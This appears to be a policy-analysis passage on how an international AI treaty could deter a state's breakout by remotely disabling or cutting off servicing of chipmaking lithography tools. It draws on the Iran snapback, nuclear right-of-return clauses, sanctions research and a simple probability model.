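Russia and China refused to recognize any of this. They objected, among other things, that the Europeans had not properly used the deal's dispute procedure. A document circulated at the United Nations (2025) similarly argues that snapback must begin with a referral under the deal. The Europeans had made such a referral in January 2020, but Sievers and Daws note that its 15-day time limit was extended without a new deadline, so lawyers could argue about whether the procedure had ever finished. On 18 October, Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 had expired.

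Their refusal weakens the sanctions considerably, because China buys most of Iran's exported oil. It could also hamper enforcement at the UN. Sievers and Daws expected snapback to revive the committee that used to oversee the sanctions, but such committees have long decided by consensus.

A similar refusal would probably do less damage to a ban on supporting lithography tools, because there are few suppliers. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. If the Netherlands and Japan honoured the ban, a withdrawing state could not get the same support from a country that rejected it. But if either of them refused, its refusal would do far more damage than Russia's did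 in the Iranian case.

### How Iran responded to the threat

Iran kept to the main nuclear limits until 2019, the year after the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions. It then broke them in stages, and in January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe the last operational restrictions. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of this material by June 2025. Throughout this period, any of the three European governments could have triggered snapback.

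Although snapback made the sanctions easy to restore, the Europeans held back for more than five years because they hoped to save the deal. Iran had also warned, in a statement recorded in Resolution 2231, that it would treat snapback as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. By using it, the Europeans therefore risked losing whatever limits and inspections remained.

The threat had some effect once the 30 days had begun. Iran had suspended cooperation with inspectors after Israeli and American airstrikes in June 2025. On 9 September, 12 days after the European notification, it agreed with the IAEA on how to resume inspections. The Europeans considered this insufficient and let the sanctions return. Iran recalled its ambassadors from the three capitals and in November declared the inspection agreement void. It had not left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) by the end of 2025.

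The members of an AI treaty might also tolerate violations for years to preserve the treaty. A formal notice of withdrawal would be harder to ignore, because nobody would have to judge whether it amounts to "significant non-performance".

Iran also had little reason to believe that compliance would protect it, since the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018 while Iran was still complying. A chipmaking state would want assurance that no single member could cut off its tools outside the treaty's procedure, as the United States could already do with its export controls.

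### The nuclear supplier's right of return

Nuclear suppliers sometimes reserve the right to reclaim equipment they have sold. In Resolution 1887, adopted in September 2009, the Security Council encouraged exporters to make this right a condition of sale. If the buyer ended the safeguards agreement that lets the IAEA inspect its facilities, or if the IAEA found the buyer in breach of it, the supplier could demand the return of the material and equipment it had provided. The supplier could also claim any plutonium or other weapons-usable material the buyer had produced with them.

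Since 1978, American law has required a similar right of return in nuclear cooperation agreements with states that do not have nuclear weapons, such as South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The right applies if the buyer tests a nuclear explosive or terminates its safeguards agreement. The law exempts agreements with recognized nuclear powers such as China. The 2008 agreement with India includes a right of return but requires the United States to pay fair market value and removal costs. Some of Australia's uranium agreements allow it to buy back its material at current prices if the customer does not remedy a breach.

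There is no well-documented case of a supplier using this right to recover equipment from an unwilling state. A reactor that has operated is radioactive, takes years to dismantle and stands on the buyer's territory. When a consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan abandoned two unfinished reactors in North Korea in 2006, North Korea would not let it remove even its construction machinery and vehicles.

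ASML could hardly remove an EUV machine without the owner's permission either, but remote disablement would work like a right of return that the supplier could exercise without entering the country. The nuclear agreements offer useful legal wording because the buyer accepts the condition before delivery, and the supplier can exercise its right if the buyer withdraws from inspections. The payment clause in the Indian agreement is also worth copying. A company such as TSMC would lose the use of very expensive machines because of its government's decision, and it might accept a shutdown clause more readily if the treaty's members promised compensation.

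### What proposed AI agreements would allow

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give the main decisions to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, which would need consensus for all proactive decisions. A state that has given notice of withdrawal remains a member for 12 months, and the voting rule does not exclude a member accused of a violation. Either country could therefore block a finding against itself.

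Several clauses in the draft come close to authorizing a shutdown of lithography tools, but none does so clearly.

| Part of the draft | What it allows | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production monitoring | AI chip production must stop at a factory that inspectors cannot track | It doesn't specify who would stop the factory, or how |
| Chip-use verification | The Council could disable AI chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance | It covers chips, not the machines that make them |
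| Dispute resolution | The Council can require a violator to give up "AI hardware" | The definition covers computers and their supporting equipment, not lithography tools |
| Protective Actions | A member can disable facilities or sabotage AI development on its own | It needs credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence |
| Withdrawal | The departing state must remove its advanced chipmaking equipment or make it permanently inoperable | The state has to cooperate |

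The clause on Protective Actions comes closest to granting authority over installed tools. A member can act without the Council's approval, but except in emergencies it can do so only as a last resort. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate, and members may still act against a state that has withdrawn. The Dutch government could cite this clause if it ordered ASML to send a disabling command.

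However, the Dutch would need evidence of what the chips were for. The draft presumes that an unauthorized training run above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, but it makes no such presumption about chipmaking. A withdrawing state could claim that its new chips were for ordinary data centres. The coalition would want to stop the machines months before any illegal training began, when that claim would be hardest to disprove.

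Another clause would make it harder for the Dutch to obstruct a shutdown. It requires members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against the development of superintelligence in states outside the treaty. But this duty would apply to measures against a withdrawing state only after its withdrawal took effect, because it remains a member during its notice period.

Other proposals offer even less. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Four include kill switches, which the comparison lists as chip controls. Three include inspections of chip factories, and two restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. None of the categories covers disabling a tool that a factory already has. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, but leave open who would run the system and what would trigger a response. Belfield's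 proposed Secure Chips Agreement would deny imports of advanced chips to states without certified AI regulation, so it too would affect only future supplies.

### Why lawful withdrawal is a problem

Without a legal justification, a government that orders a company to disable machines in another country probably violates that country's sovereignty. Ending service is much easier to justify, because states may generally stop their companies from trading with another country, even one that has done nothing illegal, unless a trade agreement forbids it.

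The most obvious justification for a shutdown is the law of countermeasures, which allows a state to respond to another state's illegal act with an act that would otherwise be illegal. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in 2001. A countermeasure must be proportionate, must aim to make the other state comply with its obligations, and should be reversible as far as possible. A software lock meets these conditions better than a command that wrecks the machine. The state taking the countermeasure should normally announce it and offer to negotiate first. The announcement would warn the factory to disconnect its tools, but urgent measures are exempt from this requirement.

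Countermeasures are lawful only in response to an illegal act, and withdrawing from a treaty under the treaty's own rules is legal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has withdrawn no longer has to comply with the treaty unless the treaty says otherwise. If it began making AI chips the next day, it might not be breaking any obligation.

The coalition would have a stronger case if the state had misused its factories during the notice period, while the treaty still bound it. A state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, as the Security Council affirmed for the NPT in Resolution 1887. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that still had working lithography tools after 12 months would already have broken its duty to remove or disable them. That breach would probably be the best legal basis for a shutdown under the draft as written.

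Scher and colleagues also rely on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, arguing that it may justify pre-emptive action because superintelligence would threaten everyone. Many international lawyers accept self-defense only against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent. Making chips does not meet that standard, so a cautious Dutch government lawyer would be unlikely to rely on this argument.

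### Agreeing to a shutdown in advance

The withdrawing state's prior consent would be a better basis, since a state cannot easily complain about something it validly agreed to. The treaty would have to say that this consent survives withdrawal, because otherwise the state could revoke it by leaving.

Some treaty obligations continue after a state withdraws or the agreement ends. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for 10 or 20 years after a state withdraws. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016, for example, but the British oil company Rockhopper could still bring a claim against it under that treaty in 2017. American nuclear agreements require safeguards on supplied equipment for as long as the buyer has it, even if the agreement ends. An AI treaty could likewise apply its shutdown clause for the working life of each lithography tool.

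The purchase contract should contain the same right. A state's withdrawal from a treaty does not cancel a contract between ASML and a chipmaker, but the contract doesn't bind the chipmaker's government, which could nationalize the factory or forbid the company to comply. The treaty clause would address the government's legal objections, and the contract would address the customer's. Taiwan would need separate arrangements because it might not be able to join the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest modeling these on Taiwan's existing nuclear safeguards agreement with the United States and the IAEA. That arrangement would need its own survival clause.

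The Security Council could also solve the survival problem by adopting a resolution when the treaty begins. The UN Charter requires members to carry out the Council's binding decisions, so the obligation would not depend on the AI treaty. As Scher and colleagues point out, the Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 even though the country had already withdrawn from the NPT. A resolution could require the Netherlands and Japan, where the toolmakers are based, to act against factories anywhere, including those in Taiwan.

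China and the United States would have to agree in advance not to veto a penalty that might be imposed on them. That is a much larger sacrifice than China and Russia made when they accepted such a rule for Iran. The Council also stated in Resolution 2231 that the Iran deal should not set a precedent for any other state.

### A vote, a snapback or an expiring authorization

A treaty could trigger a shutdown in at least three ways.

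| | Council vote | Snapback | Periodic authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the shutdown | The council decides to stop the tools | A member gives notice and the council fails to object | Nobody renews the authorization |
| Result of a deadlock | The tools keep running | The shutdown goes ahead | The tools stop, unless renewal is the default |
| Delay | As long as the members argue | 30 days on the Iranian model | Up to one authorization period |
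| Does the vendor have to act? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main danger | Paralysis | Abuse by one member | An accidental or malicious stoppage |

Governments would find a council vote easiest to accept, because a powerful member could use its vote to protect itself. For the same reason, a council vote would be almost useless against the United States or China. The treaty could take away the accused member's vote, but on a council of two, the other member would then decide alone.

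Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if one member requests a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues modelled their own challenge inspections on this procedure but require the Council to approve each one by consensus, which gives up the procedure's main advantage, that inspections go ahead by default. Even with the convention's favourable rule, no state had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, nearly three decades after the convention took effect.

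A snapback restores a suspended penalty, so the penalty must already exist. The Security Council had already imposed its sanctions on Iran, so it only had to suspend them to make a snapback possible. An AI treaty's members would need to write the shutdown rules into their national laws at the start and suspend those rules for states that complied. The treaty could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring two members to give notice together, or by allowing a snapback only after a formal withdrawal or an adverse report from inspectors.

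The 30-day period is a serious weakness for remote disablement, because the factory's engineers would know the date on which the command might arrive and would disconnect the tools beforehand if they can run offline. A snapback is therefore better suited to withdrawing service, which the factory can't avoid by disconnecting its tools.

Periodic authorization avoids that problem, and no official or executive has to take the final step. But if every renewal needed American and Chinese approval, either country could close the other's factories by doing nothing. Resolution 2231 contains a rule that could prevent this. Iran needed approval for certain nuclear purchases, and a joint commission of the nuclear deal's participants reviewed each proposal. The commission's recommendation took effect after five working days unless the Security Council voted to reject it (Sievers and Daws 2016, *Security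 Council establishes a mechanism for tasks related to the Iran JCPOA*). An AI treaty's technical body could renew authorizations in the same way, but it would lose the power to renew a state's authorization on a date set by that state's notice of withdrawal. Members' tools would then keep running during a deadlock, but a departing state's tools would still stop when their last authorization expired.

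As with the proposed automatic destruction of TSMC's factories, someone would still have to confirm that the triggering event had happened. But a written notice of withdrawal is much easier to confirm than an invasion.

Automatic rules can also fail because nobody is in office to apply them. Rulings at the World Trade Organization take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. But since 2019, the United States' refusal to allow the appointment of appeal judges has let a losing government block a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council appoints the head of the technical body, so China or the United States could block that appointment in a similar way. A treaty with periodic authorizations should let existing officials stay until their successors take over.

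Periodic authorization would also cover only new machines unless ASML and Nikon could add the feature to existing ones.

### Who gains from a notice period

A departing state can use the notice period to prepare its factories for a shutdown. But the treaty still binds the state during that time, so the treaty's inspectors can remain in the factories, and any forbidden production is a violation that could justify countermeasures. The other members can use the time to negotiate, stockpile goods the state might withhold, bring their engineers home and pass any laws they still need.

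Which side gains more depends on when the tools stop. Suppose each authorization lasts 90 days and a state gives 12 months' notice of withdrawal. If renewals ended when the state gave notice, every tool would stop within 90 days, about nine months before the withdrawal took effect. The state could not stockpile many chips, but it would also lose the use of its factories before it had broken any rule. A government that expected this might leave illegally, without notice. If renewals continued until the last day, the state could keep producing chips for the full year.

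A reasonable compromise would be to shorten a state's authorizations to 30 days once it gives notice of withdrawal, and to renew them only while inspectors could confirm where every new AI chip went. The last one would expire on the day of withdrawal. If the state expelled the inspectors, its tools would stop working within a month, while it was still bound by the treaty. Short authorizations would matter even more with the 4 months' notice that Finke recommends, because a 90-day authorization issued just before the notice would last most of that period.

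The treaty also has to say what happens if a state suspends or cancels its notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave the required three months' notice of leaving the NPT in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed it needed to wait only one more day. Under an AI treaty with the same loophole, a state could spend almost a year preparing its factories, cancel its withdrawal and later leave overnight. Any suspended or cancelled notice should lapse, so that a state that later decides to leave has to give the full notice again.

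## Whether a withdrawing state would believe the threat

Trigger rules can deter a government from withdrawing only if it expects its tools to be disabled. It has no earlier shutdown of lithography tools to learn from, so it would probably look at what happened when governments and companies cut off access to other things.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who decided | Time to act | Who paid | Did the measure hold? | How the target responded |
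|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet gas pipeline, 1982 | President Reagan | Six months from the first embargo to the wider one | European and American suppliers | No. He lifted it after five months | It kept its European suppliers, with their governments' support |
| ZTE, 2018 | The US Commerce Department | At once | ZTE and its American suppliers | No. It ended after three months | President Xi asked President Trump for help, and ZTE settled |
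| Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | The US Commerce Department | Days | Jinhua, and toolmakers through lost sales | Yes | It hoped for a reprieve and fought the criminal charges |
| YMTC, 2022 | The US Commerce Department | About a week | YMTC and American toolmakers | Yes, but Dutch and Japanese companies went on servicing | It bought more Chinese tools and grew |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft, apparently on its own | Four days after the EU's sanctions | Nayara | No. Service returned in about a week | It sued and changed its email provider |
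| Snapback on Iran, 2025 | France, Germany and the UK | 30 days, after years of waiting | Mostly Iran | Partly. Russia and China ignore it | It agreed to inspections, then cancelled the agreement |
| Nexperia, 2025 | A Dutch minister | 12 days | Carmakers, Nexperia and Wingtech | The order lasted 50 days. The court's measures continue | China restricted exports within four days |

Once someone had decided, action usually followed quickly. In most of these cases a single government or company made the decision, and the Iranian procedure let any one of three governments start the process. None of the cases required a vendor, two governments and a treaty body to agree, as a lithography shutdown might, or required anyone to disable a machine that belonged to someone else.

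The cases differ most in whether the measure lasted. Jinhua and YMTC had little power to hurt the United States, and the restrictions on them stayed in place. Washington relented over ZTE when Xi intervened, and the Dutch minister suspended his order while carmakers were short of chips. A state capable of an AI breakout would have at least as much leverage as China had in those last two disputes.

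Much of that leverage comes from harm to third parties. European suppliers suffered from the pipeline embargo, and Honda lost production over a dispute it had no part in. Hindustan Times reports that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. If a broad shutdown disabled the tools in China, companies everywhere would therefore ask for them to be switched back on.

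The table includes only measures that somebody ordered. Governments have presumably considered and dropped many others, and Japan has never banned servicing in China. Leaving out those decisions makes governments look more willing to act than they are. The table also omits threats that worked without being carried out, which makes threats look less effective than they are. Research on economic sanctions has the same problem with its data.

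### A simple model

Suppose a government is risk-neutral, which means that it cares only about average outcomes. Let V be the value of a breakout to that government and L its loss from a shutdown, including whatever part of V the shutdown would take away. Let q be the probability, in its own estimate, that someone would give the order, the vendor would obey and the tools would stop. The threat deters the government if

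qL > V.

If the loss from a shutdown would be twice the gain from a breakout, q has to be above one half for the threat to deter. If the loss would be ten times the gain, any q above one tenth is enough. A cautious government would give up its plans at a lower q, and a desperate one might go ahead at a higher q.

Suppose that ASML, the Dutch government, the United States and a treaty body must all approve a shutdown, and that each would independently approve a justified one with probability 0.8. The probability that all four approve is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so they would fail to carry out the threat more often than not, even though each is fairly reliable.

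Under the opposite rule, all four must approve the tools' continued operation, as with a periodic authorization that needs four signatures. The probability that all four oppose a justified shutdown is 0.2 to the fourth power, or 0.16 percent, so the shutdown happens 99.8 percent of the time.

The second rule makes it just as easy to disable tools by mistake. Suppose each body would wrongly favour disabling a compliant state's tools with probability 0.05. The state keeps its tools only if all four bodies decide correctly, so it would lose them 18.5 percent of the time. Intermediate rules avoid most of this problem.

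| Bodies that must favour a shutdown | Justified shutdown happens | Compliant state loses its tools | Justified shutdown happens if one body always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 41% | Less than 0.001% | Never |
| Any three | 82% | 0.05% | 51% |
| Any two | 97% | 1.4% | 90% |
| Any one | 99.8% | 18.5% | 99.2% |

Wrongful shutdowns also weaken deterrence, because they make states less sure that complying will keep them safe. *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), from the American security think tank CNAS, calls such assurance crucial for sanctions against nuclear programmes. In the model, a state that complies still expects to lose wL, where w is the probability of a wrongful shutdown, so deterrence now requires (q − w)L > V.

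When every renewal needs four signatures, q − w is 0.81. It is 0.82 under a three-out-of-four vote and 0.96 under a two-out-of-four vote, which deters best. The renewal rule makes a justified shutdown almost certain, but it deters slightly less well than the three-out-of-four vote and punishes far more innocent states.

Repeated renewals increase the risk that a compliant state loses its tools by mistake. If the four bodies had to renew authorizations every 90 days, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of error each time, a compliant state would have a 56 percent chance of losing its tools at least once in a year. This is another reason for a renewal rule to favour compliant members by default.

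All these figures assume that the four bodies decide independently, but they would see much of the same intelligence and consult one another. If they always decided alike, every rule in the table would produce a justified shutdown 80 percent of the time and a wrongful one 5 percent of the time. If they decided alike half the time and independently otherwise, unanimous approval would produce a justified shutdown about 60 percent of the time. The four-signature renewal rule would produce a justified shutdown 90 percent of the time and a wrongful one 12 percent of the time.

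Correlation therefore helps a rule that requires everyone's approval, and it makes the renewal rule less certain and less dangerous. But bodies can also influence each other in ways that lower every probability. For example, a Dutch minister might wait for Washington to go first while Washington waited for the treaty body. The 0.8 and the 0.05 are invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the real probabilities.

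### When threats of sanctions succeed

*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) argues that most successful economic sanctions work as threats, before they are imposed. If the target resists, the government that made the threat must either back down or impose the sanctions, which reduces trade for both sides. A target that expects to give in eventually does better to give in at once, so governments end up imposing sanctions mainly on the most stubborn targets. In Drezner's account, political scientists used to think that sanctions rarely work because they had mostly studied imposed ones. Only 5 of the 116 cases in the standard collection ended with a threat.

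To find more threats, Drezner turned to American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules, because in many of them US law required officials to make threats formally. In 69 percent of his 195 cases, the United States never imposed sanctions, and two-thirds of those cases ended with significant concessions. When it did impose sanctions, it got significant concessions in only 42 percent of cases.

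The gap is narrower in a larger collection of cases. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, assembled 1,412 cases, of which 40 percent never went beyond a threat. They counted 576 successes, including negotiated settlements, and 262 of these came at the threat stage. If unknown outcomes are treated as failures, the success rate was about 46 percent for cases that ended with a threat and 37 percent for those with imposed sanctions.

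Neither comparison means that a threat against a breakout would work about half the time. Governments that were easy to persuade gave in early, so the higher success rate of threats partly reflects which governments were threatened. Governments may also avoid making threats they expect to fail. Most of the demands in Drezner's cases were also much smaller than a demand to give up a possible path to superintelligence.

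These figures are also hard to apply to an AI treaty. Morgan and colleagues left out standing threats that nobody had tested, such as an American law that threatens sanctions against any country that explodes a nuclear device. Counting every country that complied would have made threats look very effective, since most countries never wanted a bomb. A shutdown clause would be this kind of standing threat, so if it worked, there would be no case to count.

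The research is more useful on which threats tend to work. Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, used the same data to test three explanations:

- **Cost to the target.** The data set already rated the expected damage as minor, major or severe, because Morgan and colleagues had coded it from news coverage of each threat. Threats of greater damage succeeded more often, but so did sanctions that governments actually imposed.
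- **Uncertainty about resolve.** They measured how many alliances separated the two countries, on the theory that close partners read each other better. Threats did better than imposed sanctions when the countries were close.
- **Embarrassment at home.** Voters may punish a leader who makes an empty threat. Threats from democracies did better than imposed sanctions, which fits this idea.

The cost finding is encouraging, because few economic measures could hurt a chipmaking country more than stopping its factories. The alliance finding is less encouraging in China's case. Walentek and colleagues also review earlier research suggesting that sanctions work less well on security questions and that governments take a threat more seriously if the threatener has carried out earlier ones. Nobody has a record of shutting down lithography tools.

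Researchers disagree about whether coalitions make sanctions more likely to succeed. Morgan and colleagues found success in 51 percent of multilateral cases and 31 percent of unilateral ones, using a strict definition that excludes negotiated settlements. Drezner, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, reports that repeated tests on older data found either no link between cooperation and success or a negative one. Coalitions may take on harder cases, and their members may quietly drop out once the losses begin. The question matters less for lithography, since no single government can stop both ASML's and Nikon's machines without another government's help or a great deal of coercion.

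Nuclear weapons are probably the closest parallel. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that American sanctions failed to halt existing weapons programmes but deterred other states from starting one. The threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law and Washington began using it regularly. If AI is similar, a shutdown clause would have most of its effect years before any notice of withdrawal, when a government was still deciding whether to plan a breakout. A state that has given notice may be as hard to stop as one that already has a weapons programme.

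### Whether anyone would act once deterrence had failed

If the state withdraws anyway and starts making forbidden chips, the threat has failed to deter it, and carrying the threat out would be expensive. Officials might well hesitate, and the state will have expected them to when it decided to withdraw.

Disabling the tools would still be worth something, because it would delay the breakout. Suppose the state needs a year of steady production to make enough chips. A shutdown after one month would prevent eleven-twelfths of that production, while one after nine months would prevent only a quarter. The drawbacks would be much the same in both cases. The argument for a shutdown is therefore strongest at the beginning and weakens with every month of negotiation, which gives the withdrawing state a reason to offer talks immediately.

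The coalition might also be able to use a shutdown only once. In *Lithography War*, the pseudonymous veteran @lithos_graphein (2026) expects a Chinese toolmaker to take over any machines that ASML abandons, and estimates that there are about 350, worth over $25 billion. The main prize would be the data they produce, which even the factories running them cannot see and which would show the toolmaker how ASML improves its designs. This is an opponent's argument against the MATCH Act, and the excitement about "LithoWorld" may exaggerate the value of the data. But the same concern would apply to machines that ASML had locked, and it gives officials a respectable reason to wait.

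How the officials weigh all this depends on how dangerous they think the breakout is. A cabinet would probably accept a terrible year for the car industry if it expected the breakout to end in an uncontrollable superintelligence, but would not if it expected only a somewhat better Chinese chatbot. The withdrawing state can form an opinion about which view the cabinet holds by looking at what each member has already given up for AI safety.

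Hesitation is therefore likely without being certain, and even a modest chance of a shutdown matters if the loss would be large enough.

### How the answer changes with the target

#### China

The believable threat against China's DUV machines is to end servicing. IO+ expects the share of working chips to begin falling 12 to 18 months after servicing stops. If servicing stopped when China gave 12 months' notice of withdrawal, its factories might run well for the whole notice period and up to six months beyond it.

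China could not quickly replace the machines. CNews (2026), a Russian technology site, relays a report in The Information that China planned to build 5 of its own DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Even if all 25 worked, they would equal about 7 percent of the 340 or more foreign machines in its factories. But Chinese suppliers' share of all chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate from the brokerage Bernstein in Hindustan Times, and L falls each year that this continues.

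For now, though, losing the factories would badly hurt China's AI plans, because China has few chips in reserve and would need new production for a breakout. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI that put China's share at only 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

China's public statements reveal little about what it believes. *If US targets ASML, Netherlands should learn from Canada*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, called a possible cutoff "less a test of China's resolve" than of Dutch courage, but China could publish that whether or not it feared a cutoff. China's actions are better evidence. In 2024, it reportedly threatened Japan with severe retaliation over a possible ban on servicing, which it would hardly have done if it thought a ban was impossible or harmless.

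Beijing has also been courting the Dutch. Ma (2026) reports in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* that the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers reaffirmed their dialogue on export controls in a joint declaration in November. A day later, the Dutch trade minister complained that Washington still allowed sales of some advanced AI chips to China while demanding tighter controls from its allies. Beijing would probably conclude that a sudden remote shutdown is unlikely, but that servicing could end and that it should work through the Dutch government to prevent this.

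#### The United States

If the United States left an agreement, it would be both the target of the shutdown and one of the four bodies that had to authorize it. If approval had to be unanimous, the probability of authorization would then be zero. If three of the four bodies were enough, the other three would all have to agree, which happens 51 percent of the time in the model.

Even that figure overstates the threat's credibility, because the Dutch government would be ordering an attack on the industry of the country that guarantees its defence. Washington could respond by stopping Cymer, in California, from supplying ASML with light sources. An American judge could also forbid ASML's staff in the United States to take part in the disablement.

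The loss would also be smaller. American companies already own most of the world's AI chips, which would keep working after a shutdown. As Koopmanschap and Barten note, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. Stopping shipments from Taiwan would hurt an American breakout more than disabling machines in Arizona, but Taiwan depends on American arms and would be very reluctant to stop them.

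Countries do sometimes threaten the United States, which was the most frequent target in Morgan and colleagues' data, with 103 cases, and by far the most frequent threatener. But no American government is likely to worry much about this particular threat. China therefore has less reason to accept a shutdown clause, since in practice the clause would apply only to China.

#### An ally with EUV machines

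Taiwan and South Korea are in the opposite position. Their most advanced factories use the EUV machines that ASML can reportedly disable, and advanced chips are so important to both economies that L would be enormous.

A withdrawing state might doubt that anyone would be willing to disable TSMC's machines, because doing so would deprive the whole world of its best chips and the United States has usually spared its allies' companies. An allied government might reasonably expect a long negotiation instead. But such negotiations can succeed. Walentek and colleagues describe how the first Bush administration threatened in 1991 to withhold $10 billion in loans from Israel unless it froze settlement building. Israel refused at first and then gave in.

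An ally probably also has less to gain from a breakout. Taiwan would be risking its protection against China, and it is hard to imagine a breakout worth that risk. The threat could therefore deter Taiwan or South Korea even if both thought it rather unlikely to be carried out, which means it works best against the countries least likely to break out anyway.

### Disconnecting the tools before giving notice

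To protect its tools, a state could disconnect them months before it gives notice, while still claiming to be a loyal member, and find out whether they run properly offline. If they do, a remote command becomes nearly useless. Suppose the four bodies would approve a shutdown 41 percent of the time, but a command had only a one-in-five chance of reaching machines that the owner had tried to isolate. Then q would fall to 8 percent, and L would have to be more than 12 times V.

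If the tools were EUV machines, ASML's monitoring would probably expose this. ASML has made no comparable public claim about monitoring its DUV machines. Hoarding parts might also be difficult. According to The Economist, ASML says its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' factories.

A disconnection is easier to detect than to interpret, since a factory might go offline because of a hacking scare. Suppose a state has a 1 percent chance of preparing a breakout in a given year. A state that is preparing one would disconnect its tools 90 percent of the time, and an innocent state would do so 5 percent of the time. After a disconnection, the chance that the state is preparing a breakout rises to about 15 percent. That would justify an urgent inspection, but shutting down the remaining tools would probably punish an innocent state.

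The treaty could make the signal clearer by requiring members to tell the inspectors before disconnecting tools. If innocent disconnections then fell to 0.5 percent, a disconnection would mean a 65 percent chance of a breakout. The treaty could also require the factory to reconnect within a few days or lose its servicing. This would stop a state from using a claimed hacking scare to keep its tools disconnected for a year.

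Periodic authorization would remove most of the incentive to disconnect the tools, because the owner would still have to defeat the authorization system to keep them running. That is harder than disconnecting them, though a government with a year to prepare and hundreds of machines to experiment on might manage it.

### Reasons to believe the threat and reasons to doubt it

The best reason to believe the threat is how quickly ASML and other toolmakers left Jinhua's factory after an American order. ASML still depends on American components and would find it very hard to refuse a serious demand. A withdrawing state also cannot be sure what ASML has built into its machines, so it would risk its chip industry by ignoring the threat. Because disabling the tools would slow the breakout, the coalition would have a rational reason to go ahead.

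A sceptical official in the withdrawing state could answer that leaving a factory is not the same as sabotaging one. No government has a clear legal power to order a remote shutdown, and the Dutch government is fighting even an American restriction on servicing. The Economist reports that many European governments fear the Trump administration is undermining their interests while seeking its own preferential deals with China. Allies who suspect each other of that would struggle to act together in a week. In the cases where the target or its friends could retaliate, someone usually gave way within months.

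The sceptical official has the better argument about a sudden shutdown, at least under present law and with China as the target. The argument is much weaker against a slow withdrawal of service, which needs fewer decisions and has happened before. A Chinese planner would be wise to expect foreign support to end eventually and the machines to keep running for about a year. The deterrent effect of that prospect depends on how long the breakout would take.

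If a government's leaders thought superintelligence would give them permanent dominance, V could be larger than L, and then even the certainty of a shutdown would not deter them. Disabling their tools might still be worthwhile to gain time.

### Whether the doubts can be reduced

Suppose again that the four bodies approve a justified shutdown 41 percent of the time, and that a command has a 50 percent chance of working. Then q is about 20 percent, and the threat deters only if L is nearly five times V. Four remedies could raise q, and the model gives a rough estimate of how much each would help.

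Delegated authority shortens the decision chain. The United States and the treaty body could approve a shutdown in advance, to take effect only if a state gave formal notice and kept its tools. Only the Dutch government and ASML would then have to act, and the chance of approval would rise from 41 to 64 percent. Wrongful shutdowns would become more common but remain rare, at 0.25 percent. However, a government can withdraw an approval it gave in advance. The treaty could make that awkward by requiring a public explanation and a delay before the approval lapsed. The target would also direct all its pressure at the remaining decision-makers, so the treaty should give them as narrow a question as possible.

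Indemnities mainly affect the vendor. If a promise to cover ASML's losses raised its willingness from 0.8 to 0.95, the chance of approval would rise from 64 to 76 percent. If ASML were the most reluctant party, with a willingness of 0.3, a promise that raised it to 0.95 would increase the chance of approval from 24 to 76 percent. Money would do less for the engineers whom China might arrest, so the coalition should also agree on how to get them out.

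**Sharing losses** would protect governments as indemnities protect the vendor. The Netherlands would face most of the lawsuits and perhaps most of the retaliation, while everyone would benefit from preventing a breakout. The members could agree to pool their stocks of magnets and simple chips, share the cost of compensation in proportion to national income, and treat retaliation against one as a reason for all of them to respond. If this raised the probability of Dutch willingness from 80 to 90 percent, the probability of approval would reach about 86 percent.

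Such promises are less reliable than money already paid into a fund. In the Nexperia dispute, European partners expressed support but could not supply the missing chips. A target would notice whether the warehouses were stocked and whether the members had set up the scheme through an international organization, since Walentek and colleagues report that such organizations seem to reduce free-riding and violations by the countries imposing sanctions.

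**Rehearsals** would test whether the command works. ASML could lock one machine during planned maintenance at a willing customer's factory, with the treaty's inspectors watching, and unlock it an hour later. This would show other members that the lock is reversible and give them evidence about the kill switch instead of rumours. If the rehearsal raised the target's estimate of the chance that a command would work from 50 to 90 percent, q would reach 77 percent with the other remedies in place. The threat would then deter whenever L was at least 1.3 times V.

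A public test of a remote command would also help a state that wanted to block the command. ASML could keep the method secret and let the inspectors report only the result, although a distrustful government might dismiss a report it could not check. A failed test would be worse than no test. Periodic authorization is easier to rehearse because everyone already knows how it should work.

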